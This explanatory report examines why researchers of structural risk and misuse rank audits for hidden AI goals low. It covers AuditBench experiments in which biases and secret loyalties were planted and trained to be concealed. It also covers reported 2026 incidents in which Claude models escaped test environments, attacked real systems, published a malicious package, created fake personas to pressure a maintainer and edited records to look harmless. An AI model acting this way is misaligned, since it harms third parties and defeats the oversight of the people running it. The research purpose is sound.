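# Why researchers of structural risk and misuse give hidden-goal detection low priority

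## What hidden-goal detection is and who ranks it low

Hidden-goal detection is AI safety research that tries to find out whether an AI model has aims it does not disclose. Researchers question the model in many ways, search its training data, and study what its internal computations represent and do (interpretability). They fear that a model could behave well during testing and pursue something else once people depend on it. This worry is mainstream in AI safety. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked 17 experts which line of research would do most to reduce existential risk. The most popular answer was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network's inner workings, with six votes in favour and two against.

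Other researchers would spend the next grant on something other than hidden-goal detection. Some worry about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. Others worry about malicious use, or about power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. They expect much of the harm to come from models that do what their operators ask and hide nothing from them. These researchers disagree about alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. One would halt a good part of it, while another has helped write well-known papers on deceptive models and thinks the subject needs more money. Several have published views only on alignment research in general, so a reader has to infer that they rank hidden-goal detection low.

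### How a model could come to have a hidden goal

A hidden goal is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose to its developers, users or auditors. A model has an aim in this sense if its outputs keep pushing towards some outcome across many different situations, whether or not it is conscious or has desires. Scheming, a narrower term, means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later.

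Such a goal could arise by accident, because developers do not write goals into a model directly. They adjust a very large number of internal parameters until the model's outputs score well on some measure, and more than one goal can earn the same score. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. A system may maximise the measure by following its instructions literally while defeating their purpose (specification gaming), or it may learn a goal that conflicts with what people wanted. Neither failure has to involve concealment, and ordinary testing may expose both. Auditors worry more about the treacherous turn, in which a system appears aligned throughout training and shows other priorities only after deployment, when it is able to act on them. Evan Hubinger, who works on this problem at Anthropic, told McLean that researchers have very little understanding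 of how changing the training procedure affects the chance of producing a deceptive model.

Someone with access to a model's training can also put a goal in the model on purpose. If the goal is to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, and nobody else knows of it, the model has a secret loyalty.

### One audit from start to finish

An alignment audit is a structured investigation of a model to find out whether it has aims its developers did not intend. Testing whether audits work requires a known answer, so researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators who do not know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025. Their model had an objective of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure, and they trained it further to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri,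 Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, reports that three of the four human teams detected it.

Human teams have not always done so well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked one team to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team could not do so with access only to the models' inputs and outputs. Several techniques that look inside the model later showed promise, but by then the investigators knew which models were underperforming on purpose, and Taylor and colleagues warn that success under those conditions is not strong evidence about a blind audit. They also could not quantify detection rates with only one team and ten models.

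These games are hard to repeat because a team cannot play again once it has learned the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the investigator's job to an AI agent and ran it thousands of times.

They planted a bias they called Contextual Optimism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model (anyone can download and modify its parameters), and had it play a fictitious assistant named PRISM-4. Another language model wrote 3,000 conversations in which PRISM-4 displayed the bias. They mixed these with 3,000 ordinary conversations and trained Llama on both sets. The resulting models often admitted to the bias when asked, which would have made the audit pointless. So they built an automated interrogator, collected the exchanges in which a model revealed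 the bias, had a language model rewrite the answers to conceal it, and trained on the rewritten versions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It was told that there was something to find, but not what. It could set the target's standing instructions and hold a conversation with it. It rarely found the bias, which is unsurprising because the bias appears only when the user is from Anthropic, and an investigator has no particular reason to claim to be from Anthropic.

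The agent then received another tool, user persona sampling, introduced by Marks and colleagues. Chat models learn from text in which a user and an assistant take turns, and the tool makes the target write the user's side. In this version, an auxiliary model prepared many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. The users that the target wrote kept claiming to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations had been full of such people. This led the agent to return to ordinary chat, present itself as staff from different AI companies and compare the answers, which revealed the favouritism. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs. None of the tools that read or alter the target's internal activity helped with this behaviour.

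### What worked across AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, using either the conversations just described or 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They also used two methods of training against disclosure, which gives 56 models. The example above uses the milder method. The harsher one also penalises the original, revealing answers.

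The behaviours vary. One model flatters, another invents citations, and another steers users towards emotional attachment. A model labelled Secret Loyalty subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy. Only some of these behaviours are hidden goals by the definition given earlier. A model that gets peppier as a conversation goes on has only a quirk, and skill at finding quirks may not carry over to finding hidden goals.

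After each investigation, the agent listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This standard is generous because an auditor of a real model could not know which of the ten to believe.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with an auxiliary model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
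| User persona sampling, with an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without an auxiliary model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and lets the target continue a piece of raw text. Prefilling forces the opening words of its answer. Both did well only when an auxiliary model supplied a wide range of inputs. Without that help, the agent did not use text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Steering towards honesty means adding a pattern to the target's internal activity that should make its answers more truthful. The steered models often claimed misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent followed false leads.

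Interpretability tools sometimes helped. One of the planted models was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up, and in one version of it the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label, revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and with that hint the agent succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 15 with prefilling and 15 with text completion, using the auxiliary model. The five tools that work on internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on those with the harsher training against disclosure.

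On the hardest combination, conversations plus the harsher training, average success across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training recipes best resembles a future frontier model. They add that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a goal that emerges diffusely, in which case real audits would be harder still. But part of the shortfall came from the investigator agent. In one model, the autoencoders flagged features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were directly relevant to the planted habit of faking solutions to test cases, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might have followed up on those features.

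### Three families of threat

Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by who or what is primarily responsible. In misuse, people use AI to cause harm, and the system may work exactly as its designers intended. In misalignment, the harmful behaviour comes from the AI system itself, despite people's good intentions. The third category, which they call systemic risk and this report calls structural risk, covers harm from competition, incentives and institutions, where responsibility is spread over so many actors that no single faulty system or bad person explains the outcome.

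Hidden-goal detection is a response to misalignment, so anyone who thinks most of the danger comes from misuse or structural risk has a reason to rank it low before looking at any experiments. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that these categories are rough, since many of the more than 1,600 risks in one catalogue do not fit cleanly into any category. They also note that misuse can produce misalignment by corrupting a model's training. A secret loyalty would be an example, because a person would be responsible for the model's hidden goal.

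Power concentration is hard to classify. Grey and Segerie count it as a systemic risk, along with mass unemployment and human dependence on machines. That seems right if one company becomes dominant merely by outcompeting the rest, but wrong for a coup, which has identifiable plotters. In a March 2025 essay, the computer scientist Stephen Casper separates systemic effects from harms that trace back to particular actors, and arranges the latter on a scale from pure accident to clear intent. A coup belongs at the intentional end. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, doubts that the distinction holds over longer periods. He wrote in a forum discussion that the slower the change, the less difference there is between grabbing power and pursuing growth to avoid being outcompeted, and he asked whether founding a company or a political party counts as a power grab. Power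 concentration can therefore be a systemic effect or the work of particular actors, and which version a researcher has in mind matters for how they rank hidden-goal detection.

### The researchers and what they have said

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the fullest structural case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that humanity could lose its influence without any coordinated bid for power by AI systems, because economies, states and cultures would no longer need human participation. They write that methods of aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". The claim is about alignment research in general and doesn't rank methods, since an insufficient method can still be the best use of additional funding. Their closest reference to hidden goals is a passing remark that the more familiar scenarios of misuse and sudden takeover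 have motivated work on keeping AIs honest, among other things.

David Krueger of the University of Montreal, one of the co-authors, had made a similar point in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023). He argued that safety is "not purely a technical problem" because it is expensive and because it is a common good, in which nobody has enough incentive to invest. He too was speaking of AI safety and alignment in general.

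Duvenaud, another co-author, fits the description of a sceptic least of all. He co-wrote *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models whose deceptive behaviour persists through safety training, and worked on catching such models with simple probes of their internal activity. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that he spends a good deal of time at Anthropic on acute loss of control. Hidden goals still matter a great deal in the future he thinks most likely, in which people gradually lose some influence and then either get alignment wrong or suffer a much faster takeover.

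Andrew Critch has written on existential risk with Krueger and separately with Stuart Russell, and has given numerical scores to whole areas of AI research. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 essay in which he estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI after it is developed and dies out as a result. He names pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as the mechanisms, none of which requires a model to conceal anything. Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought study how a few people might seize power with AI's help. The means they consider include secret loyalties, so they have a direct interest in finding at least one kind of hidden goal.

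Casper speaks most directly about the people who do this work. He argues that alignment protects only against the mistakes of responsible developers. When a commenter objected that hardly any alignment researcher believes a technical solution would be enough, Casper answered that large parts of the field act as if it would be, including most people working on "scalable alignment, interp, and deception". The last two are roughly hidden-goal detection. In June 2026 he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that the AI failures that struck him most in 2025, including a chatbot that praised Hitler, involved no deceptive alignment.

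Researchers of malicious use are harder to characterize as a group. Casper is also one of them. He works on safeguards for open-weight models that are meant to hold even when somebody retrains the model on harmful data, and he has studied the trade in non-consensual deepfakes. Alex Turner told McLean that he considered an AI takeover possible, but that it would happen because a human had asked for it. Both positions imply that an auditor would often be looking for the danger in the wrong place, though neither is a judgment on auditing itself.

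### What "low" means

Researchers rank hidden-goal detection low, in the sense used here, if they think the next researcher or dollar would do more good in other work. They can still think detection is valuable and underfunded. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that ordinary research on loss of control is "massively underinvested in" in absolute terms. He said the question of how to align a whole civilisation is even more neglected, but also much harder to make progress on. In the forum discussion he made the same point about treacherous turns specifically, saying that this risk remains underfunded and that gradual disempowerment is "much less shovel-ready" as a field. A bigger and more neglected problem can still be a worse place for the next dollar if nobody knows how to spend it, so on Duvenaud's account either kind of work could rank higher.

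Casper's view of alignment research has become more negative. In 2025 he said that companies gave alignment solutions attention out of proportion to their usefulness, though he was not claiming that such solutions should not exist. A year later he told Shapira that he was fairly sure he would press a button to stop research on automated alignment, superalignment (making systems smarter than humans do what their creators want) and scalable oversight (supervising systems too capable for people to check unaided). He was then treating such research as harmful, not just as a low priority. It is not clear whether he would include audits. They can serve the purpose he objects to, but he also told Shapira that he wants researchers to build tools for holding people accountable, and an audit can be one of those.

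An older reason for ranking the work low is unrelated to structural risk or misuse. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that whatever one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it, especially countering deceptive alignment. The AuditBench results give this some support, since clever prompting often beat tools that examine a model's internals. Better tools would answer this objection, but even a perfect detector would not answer the one from structural risk and misuse, because an obedient model has no hidden goal to find.

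## An audit finds nothing wrong with a model that does what it is told

Written out as premises, the objection from structural risk and misuse is short.

1. An audit for hidden goals compares the aims a model has with the aims it discloses.
2. Much of the harm to expect from AI will come from models whose real and disclosed aims agree.
3. Where the two agree, even a perfect audit returns a clean result.
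4. So even a perfect audit would give no warning of much of the harm to expect from AI.

This is a reconstruction, and Stephen Casper comes closest to stating it.

| | Harmful outcome | No harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal (a perfect audit flags the model) | A model behaves well throughout testing and pursues another aim once people rely on it | A research model conceals a bias that its makers planted for an auditing game |
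| No hidden goal (a perfect audit returns a clean result) | A chatbot undresses a stranger in a photograph because a user asked it to | A model translates a letter because a user asked it to |

An audit can tell whether a model has a hidden goal (the rows), but not whether something will go badly wrong (the columns), which is what people care about. The argument concerns the lower left cell, where the auditor correctly finds no hidden goal and something still goes badly wrong.

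The third premise follows from the first almost by definition. The first needs a qualification, because auditors in practice look for more than hidden goals. *Investigating models for misalignment*, a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an alignment evaluation as a test of whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, not whether it could. A test that broad might well flag a chatbot that undresses strangers in photos. But anyone at the company could have found that out by asking the chatbot to do it, and studying its internal activity would have added little.

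The remaining premise, the second, is an empirical claim made vague by the word "much". Even if it is true, a ranking also requires estimates of how much harm lies in the top row and what resources it would take to prevent that harm.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave an early reason to expect a lot of harm in the lower left cell. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), from the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, starts from the fact that a phishing email is just an email. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not available to the model that writes the email. A model therefore can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails unless it refuses to write emails at all.

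Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask a model concerns synthetic biology in general. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories accurately and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and blacklists of web addresses.

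The phishing case illustrates the third premise more clearly than the undressing chatbot does. The information that makes the request malicious never enters the model, so no interpretability tool could find it there.

The thesis is narrower than its title, because Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They exempt content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and say they do not consider aligning models useless. A 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, reasonably argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system around it, so ruling out either in advance is unhelpful.

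Hidden goals look like another exception, though the essay does not discuss them. A model waiting for a chance to pursue a hidden goal would carry that goal into every product built on it. The damage it could do would depend on the setting, but an auditor can look for the goal by examining the model alone. Jeffrey Snover's version of the idea, as summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), is that AI is a component and that safety has to be built into the whole system. That is compatible with auditing models, since engineers test components too.

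### Casper's two conditions

Casper argues that alignment can be enough for safety only if systemic effects cause no catastrophe and the people who control the AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He considers both conditions highly uncertain. He thinks that if powerful AI spreads widely, some of the leading developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

The first condition fails if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people could lose their influence even if every AI system were aligned. The second fails if a single capable developer has bad intentions. Casper does not mention audits here, but his point about alignment applies even more strongly to them, because finding a hidden goal does not remove it. If perfect alignment would not make the world safe, perfect audits would not either.

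He compares the situation with nuclear technology. He considers the technical problem of "nuclear alignment" virtually solved, because the technology reliably produces energy or destroys cities, depending on what its users want. People are still in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. He told Shapira that the 1960s were an especially risky decade, and that having survived them is no reason to feel safe now.

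The comparison assumes that the technical work has already succeeded, so it shows how much danger could remain afterward but gives little guidance on how much to spend on that work. A reactor also does not behave differently during an inspection, whereas a model might, and hidden-goal detection is meant to check for this.

A commenter on Casper's essay raised a different doubt, arguing that people can solve most coordination problems by being smarter. On this view, systems far more capable than humans would transform institutions within a few decades and make today's institutional difficulties mostly obsolete. If so, whether those systems were aligned would matter much more than the nuclear comparison suggests. Casper replied that he did not expect a small regime to replace normal institutions. The commenter answered, fairly, that this was not an assumption of the argument.

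### Three failures without a hidden goal

Casper supported the second premise with three public failures that he described to Shapira. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively sycophantic, sometimes, he said, to the point of coaching users in suicide. The same year Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler. Around the turn of 2026 Grok let users undress people in photographs without their consent.

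Casper said that researchers understood the causes of the first two failures by the end of 2023. They knew that some models were prone to flattery and sensitive to small amounts of further training, and that models overgeneralise in silly ways when developers have not tested them hard enough. Other companies did reasonably well at avoiding GPT-4o's failure. He did not count the undressing as a machine-learning problem, because the company could have prevented it by not allowing users to do it.

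He is right that none of these failures involved a hidden goal, but they are a poor sample for judging how common hidden goals are. They became known because anyone could see them, while a model that successfully concealed an aim would not be on anyone's list. Such a list is likely to contain little concealment even if concealment is common.

Casper follows these cases with a forecast. For every catastrophe that a benevolent person unforeseeably causes while following best practice, he expects 10 or 100 caused by someone who neglected best practice or wanted to do harm. This is a personal estimate that spans a factor of ten, and he gives no calculation for it. He also does not call any of the three incidents devastating.

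The ratio is also the wrong measure for ranking audits. It sorts disasters by whether a person was at fault, so it could be correct even if hidden goals were behind many of the disasters in either group. Suppose a company skips its audits and releases a model that has been scheming since training. Casper would count the resulting disaster among the 10 or 100 avoidable ones, even though an audit might have prevented it. In fact, he told Shapira that if a rogue AI ever did take over the world, he expected it to come from Musk or from some rogue actor with an open-weight system, not from the most responsible company using the best safeguards it could.

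### Claude models in other people's systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a different kind of failure, in which its models had escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the American security think tank CNAS, emphasised that no human had directed the intrusion.

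Anthropic then reported four incidents of its own, all from security exercises in which a Claude model had to retrieve a secret piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it recognised they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

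Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, all probably belonging to security vendors that scan new uploads. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the vendor's live database.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal these actions and no goal beyond the assigned task. It attributed the actions to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps.

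The UK AISI case is harder to classify. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access deliberately allowed and the developers' filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake people to pressure the maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

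This model did deceive and conceal, but no one has shown that it had a hidden goal in the sense used here. It deceived strangers to finish the task its operators had set, and UK AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing that task. The model was not obedient either, since it went well beyond what its operators wanted. The lower left cell of the table therefore contains at least two kinds of case: models that do harm because someone asked them to, and models that do harm while pursuing a task nobody meant to be harmful.

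Even the distinction between the rows is less clear than it looks in the table. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the UK AISI incident in simulation. The model resumed its work from a summary, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every sample with all 16 added. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

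Six of the seven models in that comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Their actions did not match their answers, but the mismatch is hard to describe as a secret plan. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they did not test this.

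One of Anthropic's results on the PyPI incident comes a little closer to concealment. When asked whether its actions might do real harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when it was also told that its operators would not read the answer. Evidence from interpretability tools weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It may have held back a doubt about its surroundings, but it stated its aim openly throughout.

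### What each side can take from the incidents

A sceptic about hidden-goal detection can point out that the remedies were ordinary. The programmer Simon Willison found UK AISI's result "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet connection and the disabled filters. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the 2026 incidents was a lack of monitoring. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, which gives little reason to rely more on audits.

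However, nobody involved wanted any harm, and the people running the UK tests were safety specialists. UK AISI describes its configuration as common practice in evaluations of frontier models. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he had a reservation about the monitoring. On that view, the incident is one of the cases Casper expects to be rare, in which responsible people follow the best practice of their time and something goes wrong anyway. Martin thinks it was plainly avoidable. If well-informed people can disagree about whether a documented case was avoidable, nobody can estimate the ratio of avoidable cases to the rest with much confidence. Hindsight will also tend to make cases look avoidable.

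The incidents also give a reason to value hidden-goal detection methods that do not rely on a model's own account of itself, even for failures that have nothing to do with scheming. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they reported that the models had attacked real targets because the models believed the targets were part of the simulation. The staff later wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what it said. They revised the diagnosis after a fuller reading of the transcripts, reruns with altered evidence and studies of the model's internal activity. They still trusted the written reasoning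 and the answers to follow-up questions most, so the case for interpretability here is modest.

None of this settles how more capable models will fail. To hide a goal throughout testing, a model has to recognise tests and behave consistently in them. A model that cannot do this will fail visibly, if it fails at all. One would therefore expect a record of visible failures up to 2026 whether or not hidden goals later become a serious problem.

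The better behaviour of newer models is also hard to interpret, because it may partly reflect their awareness of being tested. In Anthropic's replication of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues saw a further improvement in Opus 5.5, but they think this may be partly because the model noticed more often that someone might be evaluating its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for them to trust the findings. Evaluators can therefore learn less from good behaviour in a test than they used to, though this doesn't prove that the models have hidden goals.

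Casper and Shapira also disagree about whether people will be able to learn from their mistakes with AI. Shapira thinks there would be no second attempt with a superintelligent system, in which case companies' record of fixing failures afterwards offers little reassurance. Casper expects more room to recover from mistakes. He added that his view of who causes disasters does not depend on this, since he would expect even a sudden and final catastrophe to come from someone who had not used the available safeguards.

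### Insufficient does not mean unnecessary

Another commenter on Casper's essay, an alignment researcher, objected that showing alignment is not enough does not show that people can do without it. If nobody solves the technical problem, the commenter argued, more and more people will know how to build powerful AI that does not care whether humans live or die, and building it will be very profitable.

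The commenter compared alignment methods with laboratories at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level of containment for dangerous pathogens. The commenter said the Wuhan Institute of Virology still studies potential pandemic viruses under the much weaker precautions of BSL-2. BSL-4 was still worth inventing. Some people should develop the technology and make it as cheap and easy to use as possible, while others campaign for laboratories to adopt it, argue against the riskiest research, or work to stop bioterrorists.

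Casper agreed that it is good to have BSL-4 laboratories, but he did not accept that further progress in alignment was necessary, and he thinks such progress adds to some risks. He thought people were more likely than not already good enough at alignment. The commenter called this position coherent but mistaken, and said it deserved its own essay, because a person can believe that institutions are in bad shape without believing that alignment is easy.

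The laboratory comparison is a good argument against abandoning the technical work, but it does not help much with setting priorities, because it does not show how many people each group needs. It does weaken the inference from Casper's ratio, because some of the careless developers he worries about might use a cheap and simple audit, though the malicious ones would not.

Casper's claim that current methods are good enough is more important, and it is much less plausible for detection than for alignment in general. The AuditBench agent usually failed on the hardest models. Casper could reply that weak detectors are acceptable if models rarely acquire hidden goals. He may be right, but then the low ranking rests partly on an assumption about what training does to models, which evidence about institutions or malicious users can't settle.

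### Ngo's case against separating misuse from misalignment

All of this assumes that one can separate harms a person directs from harms that come from the model. In a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo drew on his earlier research at OpenAI and proposed dropping the distinction. He argued that once AI systems act as agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to carry out a harmful task on its own, and that what follows will look much the same as if the system had chosen the task itself.

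He thinks the technical work also overlaps. A company that monitors its models for misbehaviour needs many of the same tools as one that monitors its users. Looking for deceptive alignment resembles looking for a backdoor, a planted response to a particular input, because in both cases certain inputs radically change the model's behaviour. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, which are user inputs that get a model to do what its developers have forbidden.

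Ngo argued that which actors are involved matters more for governance. States have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, and a state would have the AI it needed whether or not anyone released a model openly, yet people usually discuss bioweapons as a matter of terrorists using openly released models. He proposed analyzing "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. Most of the time, he said, neither technical nor governance researchers need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

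The UK AISI incident fits his description fairly well. The maintainer who received the malicious code and the messages from invented people could not tell whether a criminal had ordered the attack or an agent had come up with it while solving a puzzle, and the right response was the same either way.

If Ngo is right about backdoors, the second premise is weaker, because an auditor could find some of what researchers classify as misuse. Someone who tampers with a model so that it serves them on a secret signal has misused it, and has also left a backdoor that an audit could find. This does not apply to the phishing email or the photograph altered to undress someone, because in those cases nobody has tampered with the model and it has no hidden behaviour to trigger.

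## Gradual disempowerment without hidden goals

Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe in which, unlike in most of the cases so far, nobody acts badly or carelessly. Nobody tampers with a model, gives a criminal order or skips a test, and the AI systems do what their owners ask. People lose control of their societies anyway, because those societies no longer depend on them.

### How institutions could stop needing people

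Economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people put deliberate pressure on them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems' dependence on people may matter more. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe and spread them. This dependence is easy to overlook, they write, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could manage without people.

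*Gradual Disempowerment* uses coffee as an example. Someone in a rich country can buy a cup because farmers, hauliers, baristas and others find it worthwhile to supply it. The buyer has money mainly because they too do paid work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. These figures overlap because people spend much of what they earn from work. If AI takes the work, both could fall.

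Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over the harder tasks too, which would leave people with no other work to move into. Firms would have reason to switch because they can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people must also pay minimum wages, follow safety rules and make social security contributions, and few such requirements apply to AI. Once a job looks likely to be automated, fewer people will train for it, which makes its automation more likely still.

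People would then be less able to apply pressure. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work, and a boycott achieves little if households account for a small part of demand. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens productive or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its money from oil or a similar source and can ignore its population more than other states can. Police officers and soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and officials use their discretion, but automated replacements might do neither. Elections could continue while fewer and fewer decisions depended on them.

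Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues describe beliefs and customs as competing to spread. In the past, a belief that ruined the community holding it tended to die out with that community, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. That limit disappears if AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves. Their early example, which they think did little actual harm, is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Sydney became famous, and stories about it entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

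Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not correct one another, because companies can influence both the state that should restrain them and the voters who should restrain the state. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A well-meant correction can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would no longer go hungry, but they would depend on a state that doesn't need them.

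In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift toward either outcome can happen even while each AI system successfully follows its local goals.

Parts of the argument are older. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) counts Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* as a precursor. Christiano predicted that machine learning would make people better at getting whatever they can measure, and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. He also described influence-seeking patterns inside machine learning systems that eventually cause sudden breakdowns, which is closer to what auditors look for. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell added the idea of a production web, in which companies automate internally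 to work faster and then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because those deals close faster. Once enough of these companies supply one another, neither their production nor their sales depend on human well-being, and the companies eventually become harmful.

### A firm whose AI managers pass every audit

Suppose a wholesaler that supplies supermarkets buys a set of AI managers. The table shows what happens to the firm until its directors have lost control of it, assuming an auditor who never makes a mistake.

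| What happens | What the auditor could examine | What the auditor would find |
|---|---|---|
| The AI managers choose suppliers and set prices. A human buyer approves every large order. | The models, before they start work | No hidden goal. They try to raise profits within the law and the firm's rules, and say so. |
| A rival drops human approval and can quote prices a day sooner. The wholesaler loses two contracts, and the directors ask the AI managers what approval costs. | Whether the answer is honest | An accurate estimate, with a fair account of the risks of dropping approval |
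| The directors abolish approval and dismiss the buyers. | Whether the models behave differently without supervision | The same behaviour as before |
| The directors tell the AI managers to write to the government against a bill that would make human approval compulsory. | Whether the letter serves some aim of the models' own | The arguments that the directors asked for |
| Suppliers and customers automate too. The directors no longer understand the reports well enough to overrule them. | Every updated model | No hidden goal |

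An auditor worried about a treacherous turn would look hardest at the third row, because supervision has just ended, but there is no hidden goal to find. An audit could make a difference in the second row if the models had understated the risks to get more freedom. They would then have had a hidden goal, and exposing it might have persuaded the directors to keep the buyers, though the rival would still be quoting its prices a day sooner.

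The example assumes that human approval costs more than it saves. If the buyers regularly caught expensive mistakes, the rival would regret dismissing its own. Kulveit and colleagues say that firms with strict human oversight would likely be at a significant competitive disadvantage, but they don't estimate its size or say which industries it would affect. The argument depends heavily on the size of this disadvantage, which auditing models does little to measure.

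### The research Kulveit and colleagues want

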